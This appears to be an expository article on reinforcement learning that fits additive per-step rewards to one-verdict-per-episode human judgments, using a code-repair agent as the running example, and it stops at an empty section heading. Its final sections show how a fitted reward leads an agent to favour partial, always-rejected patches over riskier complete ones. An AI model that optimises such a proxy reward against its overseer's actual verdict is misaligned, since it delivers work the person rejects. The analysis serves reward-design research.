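# How fitting additive step rewards to whole-episode verdicts distorts credit and policy

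## One verdict per episode and the step rewards fitted to it

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and feedback, an additive fit turns one score for a whole run into a separate reward for each step. An overseer scores each run once, at the end. The learner then searches for step rewards whose sums come as close as possible to the overseer's scores across all recorded runs, and trains on those rewards instead of the scores. This works well when the score is a sum of the values of single steps, as the distance a runner covers is the sum of the strides. But many scores are not sums of this kind, since someone who needs two bugs fixed, for example, may have no use for a program that still has one. The fit still produces step rewards in that case, but they can credit the wrong steps and favour the wrong behaviour.

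As an example, suppose a software agent (a program that acts by itself over many steps) repairs faulty code, and a senior engineer oversees it. The *state* is what the agent has in front of it at a given moment, such as the open file and the latest test output. An *action* is something it can do in that state, such as editing a line or running the tests. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually with some randomness. One complete run, from the bug report to the submitted patch, is an *episode*, and each pair of a state and the action taken in it is a *step*. The engineer reads the finished patch and gives a *verdict* V, which is 1 if she accepts it and 0 if she rejects it. A *step reward* r(s,a) is a number that depends only on the state s and the action a at that step, so the same edit in the same state earns the same r whatever the agent did earlier in the episode.

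### Why a learner wants step rewards

The verdict comes only at the end of the episode. If the engineer rejects a patch, the fault may lie in one edit out of sixty, and the 0 doesn't show which one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this problem, known as credit assignment, for language models. In one set-up it covers, agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per run.

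A learner can train on the verdict alone. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, samples several attempts at the same task and gives every token in an attempt the same credit, which is that attempt's verdict minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, each token in those two gets +0.75 and each token in the other six gets −0.25, even those in good steps. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the learner gains nothing from the group, which is one motive for the method in *T2SPO* (2026).

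The obvious remedy is to have the overseer score every step, but that takes a lot of work. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) give the example of self-driving cars. A person asked to rate each moment of a drive may refuse such a tedious job, or take longer than the designer can allow. Repeated questions can also bias the answers, since users who are asked about an interface too often may lose patience and rate it worse. A verdict on the whole is often much easier to give. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) use the example of a robot that folds clothes. Anyone can check the finished pile, but it is unclear what reward the robot should get halfway through a shirt.

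Expert verdicts are scarce as well as late. An engineer may judge a few dozen patches in a day. With a function r fitted to those verdicts, the learner can score thousands more practice runs without her.

The evidence that denser rewards help is mixed. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) found that outcome rewards produced no progress on extremely hard mathematics problems, while rewards for segments of a solution did. They also warn that naive rewards for partial progress are often biased and lead to inferior policies. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports preregistered comparisons in which a reward that scored each step by sampling continuations from it outperformed plain GRPO per update. But it ended 14.3 percentage points lower when both methods used the same number of tokens,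 because the continuations made up 91% of all generated text. That result concerns a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and answers that a computer can check with very little work. Dense rewards could well do better where an expert needs an hour to reach each verdict.

### The least-squares fit and the loop around it

Suppose the learner has n episodes with verdicts V₁ to Vₙ. The additive fit is the function r that minimises the mean squared difference between each verdict and the sum of the step rewards in that episode:

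$$L(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(V_i-\sum_{t} r(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\Big)^2$$

The difference inside the brackets is the *residual* of episode i. Since addition ignores order, the inner sum depends only on how often each state-action pair occurs. That list of frequencies is the *count vector* of the episode, written d, and the sum is the product d·r. The problem is an ordinary linear regression with the counts as inputs and the verdict as output. Efroni and colleagues add a small penalty λ‖r‖², which gives a unique answer even when the data leave several open:

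$$\hat r=(D^\top D+\lambda I)^{-1}D^\top V$$

Here D is the table with one count vector per row, and V is the column of verdicts. For large state spaces, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, minimise the same loss with a neural network as r. They reduce the computation by estimating the inner sum from a random sample of steps.

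An example with two actions shows the fit at its best. A walking robot can take long or short strides, and the overseer reports only the total distance. In one episode the robot takes three long strides and one short and covers 7 metres. In another it takes one long and three short and covers 5. If a long stride covers x metres and a short one covers y, then 3x + y = 7 and x + 3y = 5, and the only solution is x = 2, y = 1. Without the penalty, the fit finds exactly these values, and both residuals are zero. Because the total distance is the sum of the stride lengths, the fitted rewards also correctly predict 8 metres for four long strides, which the robot has never tried.

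Around the fit runs a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy and records the episodes.
2. The overseer gives one verdict on each.
3. The learner fits r to all the verdicts so far.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of r.
5. The agent collects new episodes with that policy, and the cycle starts again.

The overseer is involved only in the second stage. In the fourth, the algorithm maximises r without using V, so any error in r carries over to the policy.

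Assuming that the verdict is a sum of step rewards greatly reduces the number of values to learn. An agent that makes 20 yes-or-no choices can produce 1,048,576 different episodes, and a learner that knows nothing about how the verdict is built would have to learn a value for each one. An additive fit needs only 40 numbers, one for each answer to each choice. Ren and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a learner must enumerate an exponentially large space of episodes. They call the sum form "a common structural assumption" that makes the problem manageable, and they write it with an approximation sign.

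### A model in which the score is a sum by definition

Efroni and colleagues worked out what a learner can achieve when the assumption holds exactly. Their environment has a finite number of states, S, and actions, A, and each episode lasts H steps. Each step yields a hidden random reward between 0 and 1, whose average r(s,a) depends only on the state and action. After the episode, the agent sees the state-action pairs it visited but only the sum of the rewards.

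They measure success by *regret*, the expected total of the best possible policy minus that of the policy the agent used, summed over K episodes. For all their algorithms, regret grows in proportion to √K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√K. Before each episode, the version for unknown environments refits r, adds random noise to it so that the agent tries steps of uncertain value, adds a bonus for pairs the agent has rarely visited, and solves for the best policy under the result.

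An agent can fall short by at most H per episode, because the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound is informative only once it drops below H. The last column below shows when each bound does so for 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting in Efroni and colleagues | Regret bound | Episodes before the bound has content |
|---|---|---|
| Known environment, optimistic choice of policy (computationally hard) | SAH√K | 1,600 |
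| Known environment, random noise added to r | (SA)^(3/2) H√K | 64,000 |
| Unknown environment, noise and bonus (assumes SA ≥ H) | S²A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K | 12.8 million |

If the learner sees a reward after every step, the same calculation with the standard minimax rate gives 40 episodes. All these figures are for the worst case, and a learner on an easy problem may need far fewer episodes. But a guarantee that takes effect only after millions of verdicts is of little practical use when human experts have to give them.

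Besides a large K, the proofs assume that the score equals d·r plus noise that averages zero for every count vector. This holds when the score is a sum of independent rewards, but it fails if, for example, the verdict is 1 only when both of two bugs are gone. No choice of r then makes the noise term average zero on every kind of episode. However many verdicts come in, the average verdict stays above the fitted sum for some kinds of episode and below it for others, because what the analysis treats as noise is part of the verdict itself. The learner can still compute r̂, but the guarantee no longer covers it.

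Efroni and colleagues suggested extending the analysis to scores that are a more complex function of the steps. Chatterji and colleagues studied one such case, where the chance of acceptance is a logistic (S-shaped) function of a weighted sum over the episode. They too obtained a √K bound. The best policy in their setting may have to depend on the episode's history, even when the weighted sum can be split into steps. Other theoretical work still assumes that scores are additive. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives regret bounds for a learner that gets one score per segment of an episode, where each score is a noisy sum of the rewards in that segment.

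### What additivity requires

A verdict V is *additive* if some function r exists such that V equals the sum of r(s,a) on every possible episode. A fit with zero residual on the recorded episodes shows only that the sum equals V on those episodes, not on all possible ones.

Distance run is additive, and Ren and colleagues give two more examples, the time a navigation task takes and the number of products a process makes. Two consequences of the definition help to identify verdicts that are not additive. Episodes with the same count vector must receive the same verdict. And if two episodes together contain exactly the same steps as two others together, the verdicts of each pair must have the same total.

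The repair agent supplies three verdicts that break these rules, if its state shows the file at hand and no record of earlier work.

Suppose first that the engineer accepts a patch only if it fixes a bug in each of two files. This is a *conjunctive verdict*. In one pair of patches, the first fixes both bugs and the second fixes neither. In another pair, each patch fixes a different one of the two bugs. Both pairs contain one fix and one omission in each file, so additive step rewards must give them the same total. But the verdicts total 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so no additive step rewards can reproduce all four verdicts.

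Next, suppose the job includes backing up a database and then converting it to a new format. The engineer accepts a run that backs up first (verdict 1) and rejects one that converts first (verdict 0), which makes the verdict *order-dependent*. Both runs contain the same two steps, so any step rewards give them the same sum and cannot match both verdicts.

Last, two modules write dates, and the engineer accepts either day-first or month-first format as long as both modules use the same one. The two consistent patches earn 1 each, for a total of 2, and the two mixed patches earn 0 each, for a total of 0. Each pair of patches uses each format once in each module.

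A state that included more information would change all three results. If the state at the final step listed everything the agent had done, a reward on that step alone could equal the verdict. Whether a verdict is additive therefore depends on both the overseer and the information the step reward takes as input.

Conjunctive verdicts are common in the evaluation of agents. The reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) split each web task into subgoals and recorded the share of subgoals met so far, usually with equal weights, and the first step at which all of them held. A run that meets three of four equally weighted subgoals has a progress score of 0.75 but is still incomplete. Some scores, however, are nearly additive. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how the steps of written instructions for language-model agents contribute to performance,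 and described the interactions between steps as "largely additive rather than synergistic". They also report benchmark rewards where performance jumps abruptly, so near-additivity needs to be checked for each task.

### Contributions that must sum to the outcome

The idea that step contributions should add up to the outcome is still in use. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) train teams of three language-model agents using another model, the coach, which rates actions one at a time. They propose, but have not yet tested, a coach that works backwards from the final outcome. It would credit part of the outcome to the last step, pass the unexplained remainder to the step before, and continue to the first. The contributions should sum approximately to the outcome, which the designer can enforce through the coach's instructions or by rescaling afterwards.

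The sum requirement doesn't determine how to divide credit among the agents in their data-science team. One agent prepares the data, a second trains a model, and a third writes the predictions. The third needs both the first agent's test file and the second's model to have anything to submit. If the run succeeds with an outcome of 1, shares of one third each meet the requirement, and so do shares of 1, 0 and 0. An instruction in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) sets the shares by convention, counting each step of a correct five-step run as one fifth of the task.

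Other systems define their step rewards so that the sum is exact. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), each turn of a conversational agent earns the change in estimated progress, except the last, which earns the outcome minus the credit already given. The intermediate estimates cancel, so the total always equals the outcome. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) contains a similar theorem, in which each step's contribution is the change it makes in the expected outcome, and the contributions sum to the actual outcome minus the outcome expected at the start. Such cancellation is exact even when the score is not additive, as *Turns Matter* (2026) notes for its own version.

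These sums are compatible with any verdict because a contribution may depend on everything that came before it. If the agent in the two-bug example fixes each bug independently with probability 0.5, the chance of acceptance starts at 0.25. Fixing the first bug raises it to 0.5, and then fixing the second raises it to 1, so the two fixes contribute 0.25 and 0.5. If the agent skips the first bug, the chance falls to 0, and fixing the second contributes nothing. The same fix to the second bug is therefore worth 0.5 in one episode and 0 in the other, but a step reward r(s,a) that does not depend on the first file must give it the same value in both.

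## Why fitted credit depends on the policy that collected the data

The additive fit gives the second fix a single value, which is a compromise between episodes with the first fix and episodes without it, weighted by how often each case occurs in the data. The policy that collected the data sets those frequencies, so two agents that work for the same engineer can end up with different step rewards for the same fix.

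### The normal equations

Suppose the dataset is so large that its averages have settled, and leave out the small penalty λ for the moment. Write E[·] for an average over the recorded episodes. The fit then minimises E[(V − d·r)²], where d is the count vector of an episode. At the minimum, the derivative of this loss with respect to each step reward is zero, which gives one equation for every state-action pair j:

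$$E\big[d_j\,(V-d\cdot\hat r)\big]=0$$

These are the *normal equations*. The round brackets contain the residual, and d_j is the count of pair j. If a step occurs at most once per episode, its equation makes the average fitted sum equal the average verdict among the episodes that contain the step. The fit may be far off on single episodes, as long as the errors cancel within each such group.

The equations also show when the mix of episodes matters. Pick any fixed step rewards r* and write the verdict as V = d·r* + g, where g is the part that r* fails to reproduce. If the recorded episodes vary enough to give a unique answer, solving for the fit gives

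$$\hat r=r^{*}+E[dd^\top]^{-1}E[d\,g]$$

If the verdict is additive, we can choose r* so that g is zero on every possible episode. The last term then disappears, and the fit returns r* no matter which policy collected the data. If the verdict is not additive, every choice of r* leaves g nonzero on some episodes. The last term then depends on averages over the recorded episodes, so it can change when the mix of episodes changes.

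The same result can be described geometrically. Treat each way of scoring the recorded episodes as a point, and let the squared distance between two points be the average squared difference between their scores. The scores that step rewards can produce form a flat surface, like a plane in ordinary space. The additive fit is the point on that surface nearest to the verdicts, called the *projection* of the verdicts onto the surface. The residual is the line from that point to the verdicts, and it is *orthogonal* to the surface (it meets it at a right angle). If the verdicts lie on the surface, the fit matches them exactly, however distance is measured. Otherwise, the nearest point depends on the distance measure, which here gives the most weight to the most common episodes.

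Even when the verdict is additive, episodes determine the step rewards only as far as they vary. Suppose that for each bug the agent takes either a fixing step or a skipping step. Adding 1 to both rewards for the first bug and subtracting 1 from both rewards for the second leaves the sum of every episode unchanged, so more data cannot determine the individual rewards. This shift also leaves each bug's credit unchanged, where credit is the reward for fixing minus the reward for skipping.

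Efroni and colleagues prove an error bound for additive scores that weights the error in each direction by how much the recorded episodes vary along that direction. Where the episodes don't vary, the weight comes only from the penalty λ, so the error can stay large after any number of episodes.

### What statisticians know about misspecified linear models

In regression terms, an additive fit to a non-additive verdict is *misspecified*, because no choice of coefficients matches the average verdict at every input. White (1980) treated such fits as approximations in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*. According to *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014), Huber and White showed that least-squares estimates converge to well-defined values under weak conditions, even when the model is misspecified.

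But those values are specific to one mix of inputs. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) write, "When models are approximations, it matters where the approximation is made." An earlier version, *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014), shows that when the relation between the inputs and the average output is fixed, the best-fitting coefficients depend on how often each input occurs if and only if that relation is nonlinear. Two studies with the same variables and model can therefore report different coefficients without either having made a mistake.

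The regression that fits step rewards predicts each episode's verdict from its step counts. Two teams could have the same engineer judge patches from two different agents, run the same regression, and get different credits for the same edit. If the verdict depends on the order of the steps, the average verdict for given step counts can change with the policy, and a fitted credit may change sign.

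A coefficient can also change sign with ordinary data. The companion paper, *Models as Approximations — Part II* (2016), calls a coefficient well-specified if it stays the same under every mix of inputs. Buja and colleagues took a regression that relates the number of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts to features of each tract. They refitted it to the same data several times, each time giving more weight to tracts near a chosen value of one feature. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative when tracts with a low percentage had more weight, and positive when tracts with a high percentage did.

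Researchers can easily overlook this effect because standard practice treats regression inputs as fixed, even when they are as random as the output. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls it perilous to ignore that randomness when the model is misspecified.

Fitted rewards therefore vary between batches of episodes even if the overseer is perfectly consistent. Suppose an agent fixes each of two bugs independently half the time, and the engineer accepts a patch only if both are gone. The fitted credit for each fix is 0.5 in a very large dataset, but across batches of 100 episodes it has a standard deviation of about 0.05, only because each batch contains a slightly different mix of patches. If the verdict were additive and had no noise, every batch with enough variation to determine the credit would give the same value.

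In *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) minimise the same squared loss, with later steps discounted, and prove that the hidden step rewards can be identified from the data. Like the guarantees of Efroni and colleagues, the proof covers only additive scores, because the model defines an episode's outcome as the discounted sum of the step rewards.

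### Credit for two subtasks that must both succeed

Let x₁ be 1 if the agent fixes the first bug and 0 if it skips it, and define x₂ in the same way for the second. The conjunctive verdict is V = x₁x₂. Suppose the data-collecting policy fixes the bugs independently, at rates p₁ and p₂. The product can be rewritten as

$$x_1x_2=p_2x_1+p_1x_2-p_1p_2+(x_1-p_1)(x_2-p_2)$$

The first three terms form a sum of step rewards. The last term averages zero over all episodes. Because the fixes are independent, it also averages zero over the episodes that contain the first fix and over those that contain the second, so it satisfies the normal equations and must be the residual. The fit gives the first fix a credit of p₂ and the second a credit of p₁. It also gives every episode a constant of −p₁p₂, which comes from the rewards for skipping.

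Each credit is an average effect on the verdict, so it equals the rate at which the agent does the *other* subtask. Doing the first subtask changes the verdict only in episodes where the agent also does the second, and those make up a share p₂ of the data.

Consider two agents with opposite habits. Agent A fixes the first bug in 90% of episodes and the second in 20%, and agent B does the reverse. Their fits assign these sums to the four kinds of patch:

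| Patch | Verdict | Share of A's episodes | Sum fitted to A | Share of B's episodes | Sum fitted to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes neither bug | 0 | 8% | −0.18 | 8% | −0.18 |
| Fixes only the first | 0 | 72% | 0.02 | 2% | 0.72 |
| Fixes only the second | 0 | 2% | 0.72 | 72% | 0.02 |
| Fixes both | 1 | 18% | 0.92 | 18% | 0.92 |

Agent A rarely writes a patch that fixes only the second bug, and the fit to A's data scores such a patch 0.72 even though the engineer rejects it. Agent B often writes such patches, and the fit to B's data scores them 0.02. The credit for fixing the first bug is 0.2 in the fit to A's data and 0.9 in the fit to B's. Both fits have a mean squared error of 0.0144, so the error gives no reason to prefer either one.

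The fitted credit for fixing the first bug still correctly predicts how acceptance changes if the agent fixes that bug more often and its rate on the second bug, p₂, stays the same. The acceptance rate is p₁p₂, so it rises by p₂ for each unit of increase in p₁, and p₂ is exactly the fitted credit. The credit becomes outdated when p₂ changes, which is likely once the agent trains on the fitted rewards.

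The same reasoning applies to other verdicts on independent yes-or-no subtasks. The credit for a subtask is the average change in the verdict from doing it, with the other subtasks done as often as they are in the data. For example, if the engineer accepts a patch that repairs either of two functions, the credit for the first repair is 1 − p₂, the share of episodes in which the second is missing. This credit falls as the agent improves, whereas it rises when the verdict requires both repairs.

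### Ten subtasks and a 198-fold change in credit

With n independent subtasks that must all succeed, the credit for each is the product of the rates of all the others. If every subtask has the same rate p, each credit is p^(n−1) and the constant is −(n−1)pⁿ. The share of the variation in verdicts that the fit explains is

$$\frac{n\,p^{\,n-1}(1-p)}{1-p^{\,n}}$$

The share of the variance in verdicts that the fitted sums explain is the variance of the fitted sums, n·p^(2n−1)(1−p), divided by the variance of the verdicts, pⁿ(1−pⁿ). The results for ten subtasks are below.

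| Rate per subtask, p | Episodes accepted | Credit per subtask | Variance explained | Fitted sum of a complete run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.040 | 12% | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 0.387 | 59% | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.914 | 96% | 0.996 |

The overseer applies the same rule in every row, but credit is about 198 times as large at a completion rate of 0.9 as at 0.5. This is because a single subtask changes the verdict far more often when each of the other nine is likely to be done. At 0.5, the fit scores a complete run at only 0.01, hardly more than a failed one.

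The fit improves towards the bottom of the table because the episodes become more alike, not because the verdict becomes more nearly additive. At a rate of 0.99, most episodes are complete, and most of the others miss exactly one subtask. An additive function can reproduce these verdicts almost perfectly by giving 0.996 to complete runs and 0.08 to runs that miss one subtask. The same function gives −3.57 to a run that misses five subtasks, although the engineer would give it 0, like any other incomplete run. Buja and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a linear model looks well-specified over a narrow range of inputs and fails over a wider one. A good fit to a skilled agent's episodes is therefore weak evidence that the function will fit other kinds of episodes.

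When the completion rates differ, the subtask completed least often gets the most credit. If the agent completes each of nine subtasks at a rate of 0.9 and the tenth at 0.1, the tenth gets a credit of 0.387 and each of the others gets 0.043. This is often useful because the tenth subtask is the one that most often prevents acceptance. But the credit depends on the agent's current weakness and will be wrong once the agent has overcome it.

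The learner fits r to old and new verdicts together, which delays the update. Suppose half the episodes come from a policy that completes each of ten subtasks at a rate of 0.5, and half from a later policy with a rate of 0.9. The pooled fit gives each subtask a credit of 0.092, less than a quarter of the 0.387 that fits the current policy. It is also below 0.195, the average of the credits fitted to each policy separately. The pooled credit differs from this average because mixing the policies makes the subtasks correlated, since an episode with many completed subtasks probably came from the better policy.

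### A perfect fit that gives the first subtask no credit

Each fit so far has left some error that a designer could notice. But a policy can produce data that the additive model fits exactly, even though the verdict is conjunctive.

Suppose the agent attempts the second bug only after it has fixed the first. Its episodes then contain neither fix, the first fix alone, or both, with verdicts of 0, 0 and 1. On these data the verdict always equals x₂, so the only exact fit gives the second fix a credit of 1 and the first a credit of 0. New episodes from the same policy would not reveal a problem, because they contain the same three kinds of patch. For a patch with the second fix alone, the fitted sum is 1 but the correct verdict is 0.

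If the agent worked in the opposite order, all the credit would go to the first bug. Likewise, if an agent works through ten subtasks in order and stops at the first failure, the tenth gets a credit of 1 and the other nine get nothing.

A few episodes of the missing kind change the credits, though not in proportion to their number. For two subtasks, the normal equations have a closed solution for any mix of episodes. Let a be the share with neither fix, b the share with only the first, c the share with both and e the share with only the second. The credits are

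$$\text{first}=\frac{1/a+1/b}{1/a+1/b+1/c+1/e},\qquad \text{second}=\frac{1/a+1/e}{1/a+1/b+1/c+1/e}$$

Because of the reciprocals, the rarest kind of episode most influences how the credit divides. In the next table, the other three kinds each make up an equal share of the remaining episodes.

| Share of episodes with only the second fix | Credit for the first fix | Credit for the second fix | Fitted sum for the second fix alone |
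|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Random exploration helps, but a 1% rate changes the credits only slightly. To reach equal credit in this example, the agent would have to spend a quarter of its episodes on patches that the engineer always rejects.

At the other extreme, an agent may always fix both bugs or neither, for instance because it searches for a faulty line and replaces every copy. The data then contain only two kinds of episode, and the normal equations determine only that the two credits sum to 1. Credits of 0.5 and 0.5 fit perfectly, and so do 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. The penalty λ makes the learner pick the smallest rewards that fit, which here means equal credit. The verdicts would be the same if the engineer cared about only one of the bugs, so the equal split comes from the penalty.

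If the two subtasks almost always occur together, how credit is split between them depends almost entirely on the few episodes in which only one occurs. For example, if 490 of 1,000 episodes fix neither bug, 485 fix both, 20 fix only the first and 5 fix only the second, the fitted credits are 0.20 for the first fix and 0.80 for the second. Swapping the 20 and the 5 would swap the credits, even though the other 975 episodes would be unchanged.

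### Randomized return decomposition and uniform credit

A long episode usually contains many steps that occur together, so that many sets of step rewards fit the verdicts equally well. *Randomized return decomposition*, the sampling method of Ren and colleagues, favours sets in which the rewards within an episode are similar. The method draws K of an episode's T steps at random, adds up their rewards, multiplies the result by T/K, and compares this estimate with the verdict. The estimate is right on average but varies with the draw, and the squared loss counts that variation as error. Their first theorem shows that the method minimises

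$$L(r)+E\Big[T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\cdot\frac1K\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big]$$

where L is the ordinary additive loss and Var(r) is the variance of the step rewards within one episode. If the learner uses all the steps (K = T), the second term is zero and the result is the additive fit. If it uses one step at a time (K = 1), each step reward has to predict the whole verdict on its own. For episodes of equal length, Ren and colleagues prove that the best reward for a step is then the average verdict of the episodes that contain it, divided by T. They call this *uniform reward redistribution*, because it divides each verdict equally among the steps of its episode.

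Uniform redistribution and the additive fit can disagree strongly. Suppose the earlier agent, which attempts the second bug only after fixing the first, produces its three kinds of episode equally often. Half of the episodes with the first fix succeed, as do all those with the second. With two steps per episode, uniform redistribution gives the first fix a credit of 0.25 and the second 0.5, whereas the additive fit gave them 0 and 1. In this example, the penalty restores some credit to the first fix, which the engineer requires.

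Uniform redistribution rewards any step that tends to accompany success, which can be a disadvantage when the step is useless. Suppose the verdict depends only on the first of two steps, which the agent does half the time. The agent does the useless second step in 80% of the episodes that contain the first and in 20% of the others. The additive fit recovers the correct credits of 1 and 0, while uniform redistribution gives 0.5 and 0.3. The credits from uniform redistribution therefore depend on the data-collecting policy even when the verdict is additive. They match those of the additive fit, divided by the number of steps T, only if the agent does each step independently of the others.

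Values of K between 1 and T give intermediate results, and the penalty reduces credit for a single decisive step much more than credit for a habit that runs through the whole episode. Consider episodes of 1,000 steps that are identical except for one step that decides the verdict. The additive fit gives that step a credit of 1. Minimising the penalised loss gives it K/T, which is 0.064 for K = 64, the default in the experiments of Ren and colleagues. If accepted and rejected episodes instead differ in all 1,000 steps, the learner can spread the reward evenly. The variance within each episode is then zero, so the penalty does not shrink the total difference in reward between accepted and rejected episodes.

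The experiments were probably favourable to even credit. Ren and colleagues trained simulated robots to move, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and gave the learner only the total reward at the end instead of the usual reward at each step. In most environments, the version with the variance penalty learned faster and reached better policies than the version without it. They also tested values of K from 1 to 128. Larger values generally did better, but gains beyond 64 were marginal except in HalfCheetah, the task with the longest average episodes. Every total in these tests was an exact sum of step rewards. The results therefore show that the penalty can help a learner estimate step rewards that exist, but the experiments did not test it on conjunctive verdicts.

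### Credits that do not depend on the data

Another way to summarise a verdict with one number per subtask is to fix the weight of each combination in advance. Game theory has two well-known rules of this kind for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Here the subtasks take the place of the members.

The *Banzhaf value* of a subtask is the average change in the verdict from doing it, with every combination of the other subtasks counted equally. An agent that does each subtask independently with probability 0.5 produces all combinations equally often, so the additive fit to its data gives exactly the Banzhaf values. With ten required subtasks, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512 (about 0.002), and the ten values sum to only about 0.02.

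The *Shapley value* instead credits each subtask with the change in the verdict from completing it, averaged over all orders in which the subtasks could be completed. Under a conjunctive verdict, only the last subtask completed changes the verdict. Each of the ten subtasks comes last in a tenth of all orders, so each gets a credit of 0.1, and the credits sum to 1.

Both values are additive fits under a particular weighting. The Shapley fit must exactly match the verdict when all subtasks are done and when none are. It weights every other combination of s of the n subtasks in proportion to (s−1)!(n−s−1)!, which favours combinations that are nearly empty or nearly complete. If the subtasks are independent and all have the same rate p, the Shapley value is also the average of the fitted credit over all p from 0 to 1. With ten required subtasks, this average is the integral of p⁹ from 0 to 1,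 which is again 1/10.

Fixed weights remove the dependence on the policy, but they require more verdicts. For agents that attempt the second bug only after the first, both values give each fix 0.5, but calculating them requires a verdict on a patch with only the second fix. Ten subtasks have 1,024 combinations, including many that no sensible agent would produce. An overseer who can state her rule in advance may fill in the verdicts without inspecting patches, but then there is less need to fit step rewards.

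Fixed weights may also suit the current policy poorly. For an agent that completes each of ten subtasks 90% of the time, doing one more subtask raises the chance of acceptance by 0.387 on average. The Banzhaf value of 0.002 is correct for an agent that chooses by coin toss, and the Shapley value of 0.1 is an average over agents of all skill levels. Either value can fairly describe the engineer's rule and still be a poor estimate of what this agent gains from another fix.

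### Step labels made by sampling continuations

Developers of language models often train process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, without fitting a sum of step rewards. They stop a solution after a given step, have a model finish it many times, and label the step with the share of continuations that reach a correct answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these labels with additive scoring and notes that the labels depend on the policy that writes the continuations and on how it samples them.

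In the two-bug example, sampled labels depend on the policy in much the same way as additive credit. If the agent has just fixed the first bug and continues with a policy that fixes the second at a rate of p₂, the label is p₂, the same as the additive credit. If the agent skips the first bug, the label is 0. The methods differ on the second bug. Fixing it gets a label of 1 if the first fix is in place and 0 if it isn't, whereas the additive credit is p₁ in both cases. Sampling therefore avoids the compromise between histories, but its labels still depend on how well the agent performs the remaining steps.

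With ten required subtasks, the label after a correct first step is p⁹, where p is the continuing policy's chance of completing each subtask. As in the table, the label is 0.002 if p is 0.5 and 0.387 if p is 0.9. The number of continuations also affects the label. If a designer draws eight and marks the step as good when at least one succeeds, a correct first step is marked good 1.6% of the time with the weaker policy and 98% of the time with the stronger one.

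Jia and colleagues also object that additive scoring gives every step equal credit, whichever step was responsible for the outcome. This is true for a single episode, where the squared loss pushes the reward of every step in the same direction by the same amount. But it isn't true of the finished fit, because each step is also corrected by all the other episodes in which it occurs. For example, the steps of the agent that attempts the bugs in order end up with credits of 0 and 1.

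They object to sampled continuations because later steps can hide errors. The label measures how likely the rest of the solution is to succeed, not whether the step is correct. If the repair agent breaks a working function and the policy that continues from there reverses the edit in nine cases out of ten, the faulty edit can still get a label close to 0.9. With a weaker policy that never reverses it, the same edit would get a label of 0.

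## Rewards for partial progress under an all-or-nothing verdict

Fitted credits vary with the data. But any set of step rewards that ranks a finished job above an untouched one also rewards some unfinished job, even though the overseer gives both the unfinished and the untouched job a verdict of 0.

If a job has n required subtasks with credits c₁ to cₙ, a run earns the sum of the credits for the subtasks it completes, relative to a run that completes none. A complete run scores higher than that baseline only if the credits add up to more than zero, so at least one credit must be positive. An agent that completes only that subtask earns its credit even though the verdict is 0. A designer could remove this reward by making every credit zero or negative, but then the agent would have no reason to finish the job.

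Rewarding partial progress can be harmless. If every credit is positive and every subtask is certain to succeed and carries no penalty, the complete run has the highest sum, so an agent that maximises the sum will finish the job. Problems begin when finishing involves a risk or a penalty, or when the agent can collect the same reward more than once.

### Nine certain subtasks against an 85% chance of all ten

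Let each of the n subtasks have the same credit c, and give the agent two approaches. The cautious approach completes k subtasks for certain and never completes the rest. The bold approach completes all n with probability q and otherwise none, like a rewrite of a program that either works or fails to compile. The cautious approach earns kc and the bold one earns qnc on average, so the agent prefers caution whenever

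$$\frac{k}{n}>q$$

The cautious approach is certain to complete nine of the ten subtasks, for a credit of 9c. The bold approach has an 85% chance of completing all ten and otherwise earns nothing, for an expected credit of 8.5c. The agent therefore chooses the cautious approach, and the engineer rejects every patch, though she would have accepted 85% of the bold ones. The size of c doesn't affect this choice, which is the same at 0.002 as at 0.387.

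Longer jobs make this worse. An agent that can be sure of completing all subtasks but one will prefer that to any chance of full success below 1 − 1/n, which is 90% for ten subtasks and 99% for a hundred. Unequal credits do not help, because the smallest of n positive credits is at most 1/n of their total, so an agent that skips only that subtask keeps at least 1 − 1/n of the reward. In the earlier example, where nine subtasks are completed at a rate of 0.9 and the tenth at 0.1, an agent that skips one of the nine keeps 94% of the total credit.

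The result depends on how many subtasks a failed bold attempt completes. If it completes five, the bold approach averages 9.25 subtasks and receives the higher reward. The step rewards can also mislead when the cautious approach sometimes succeeds. An agent that completes each of ten subtasks independently 90% of the time also averages nine, so it receives more reward than the original bold approach, although the engineer accepts only 35% of its patches.

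### A subtask that costs more than its credit

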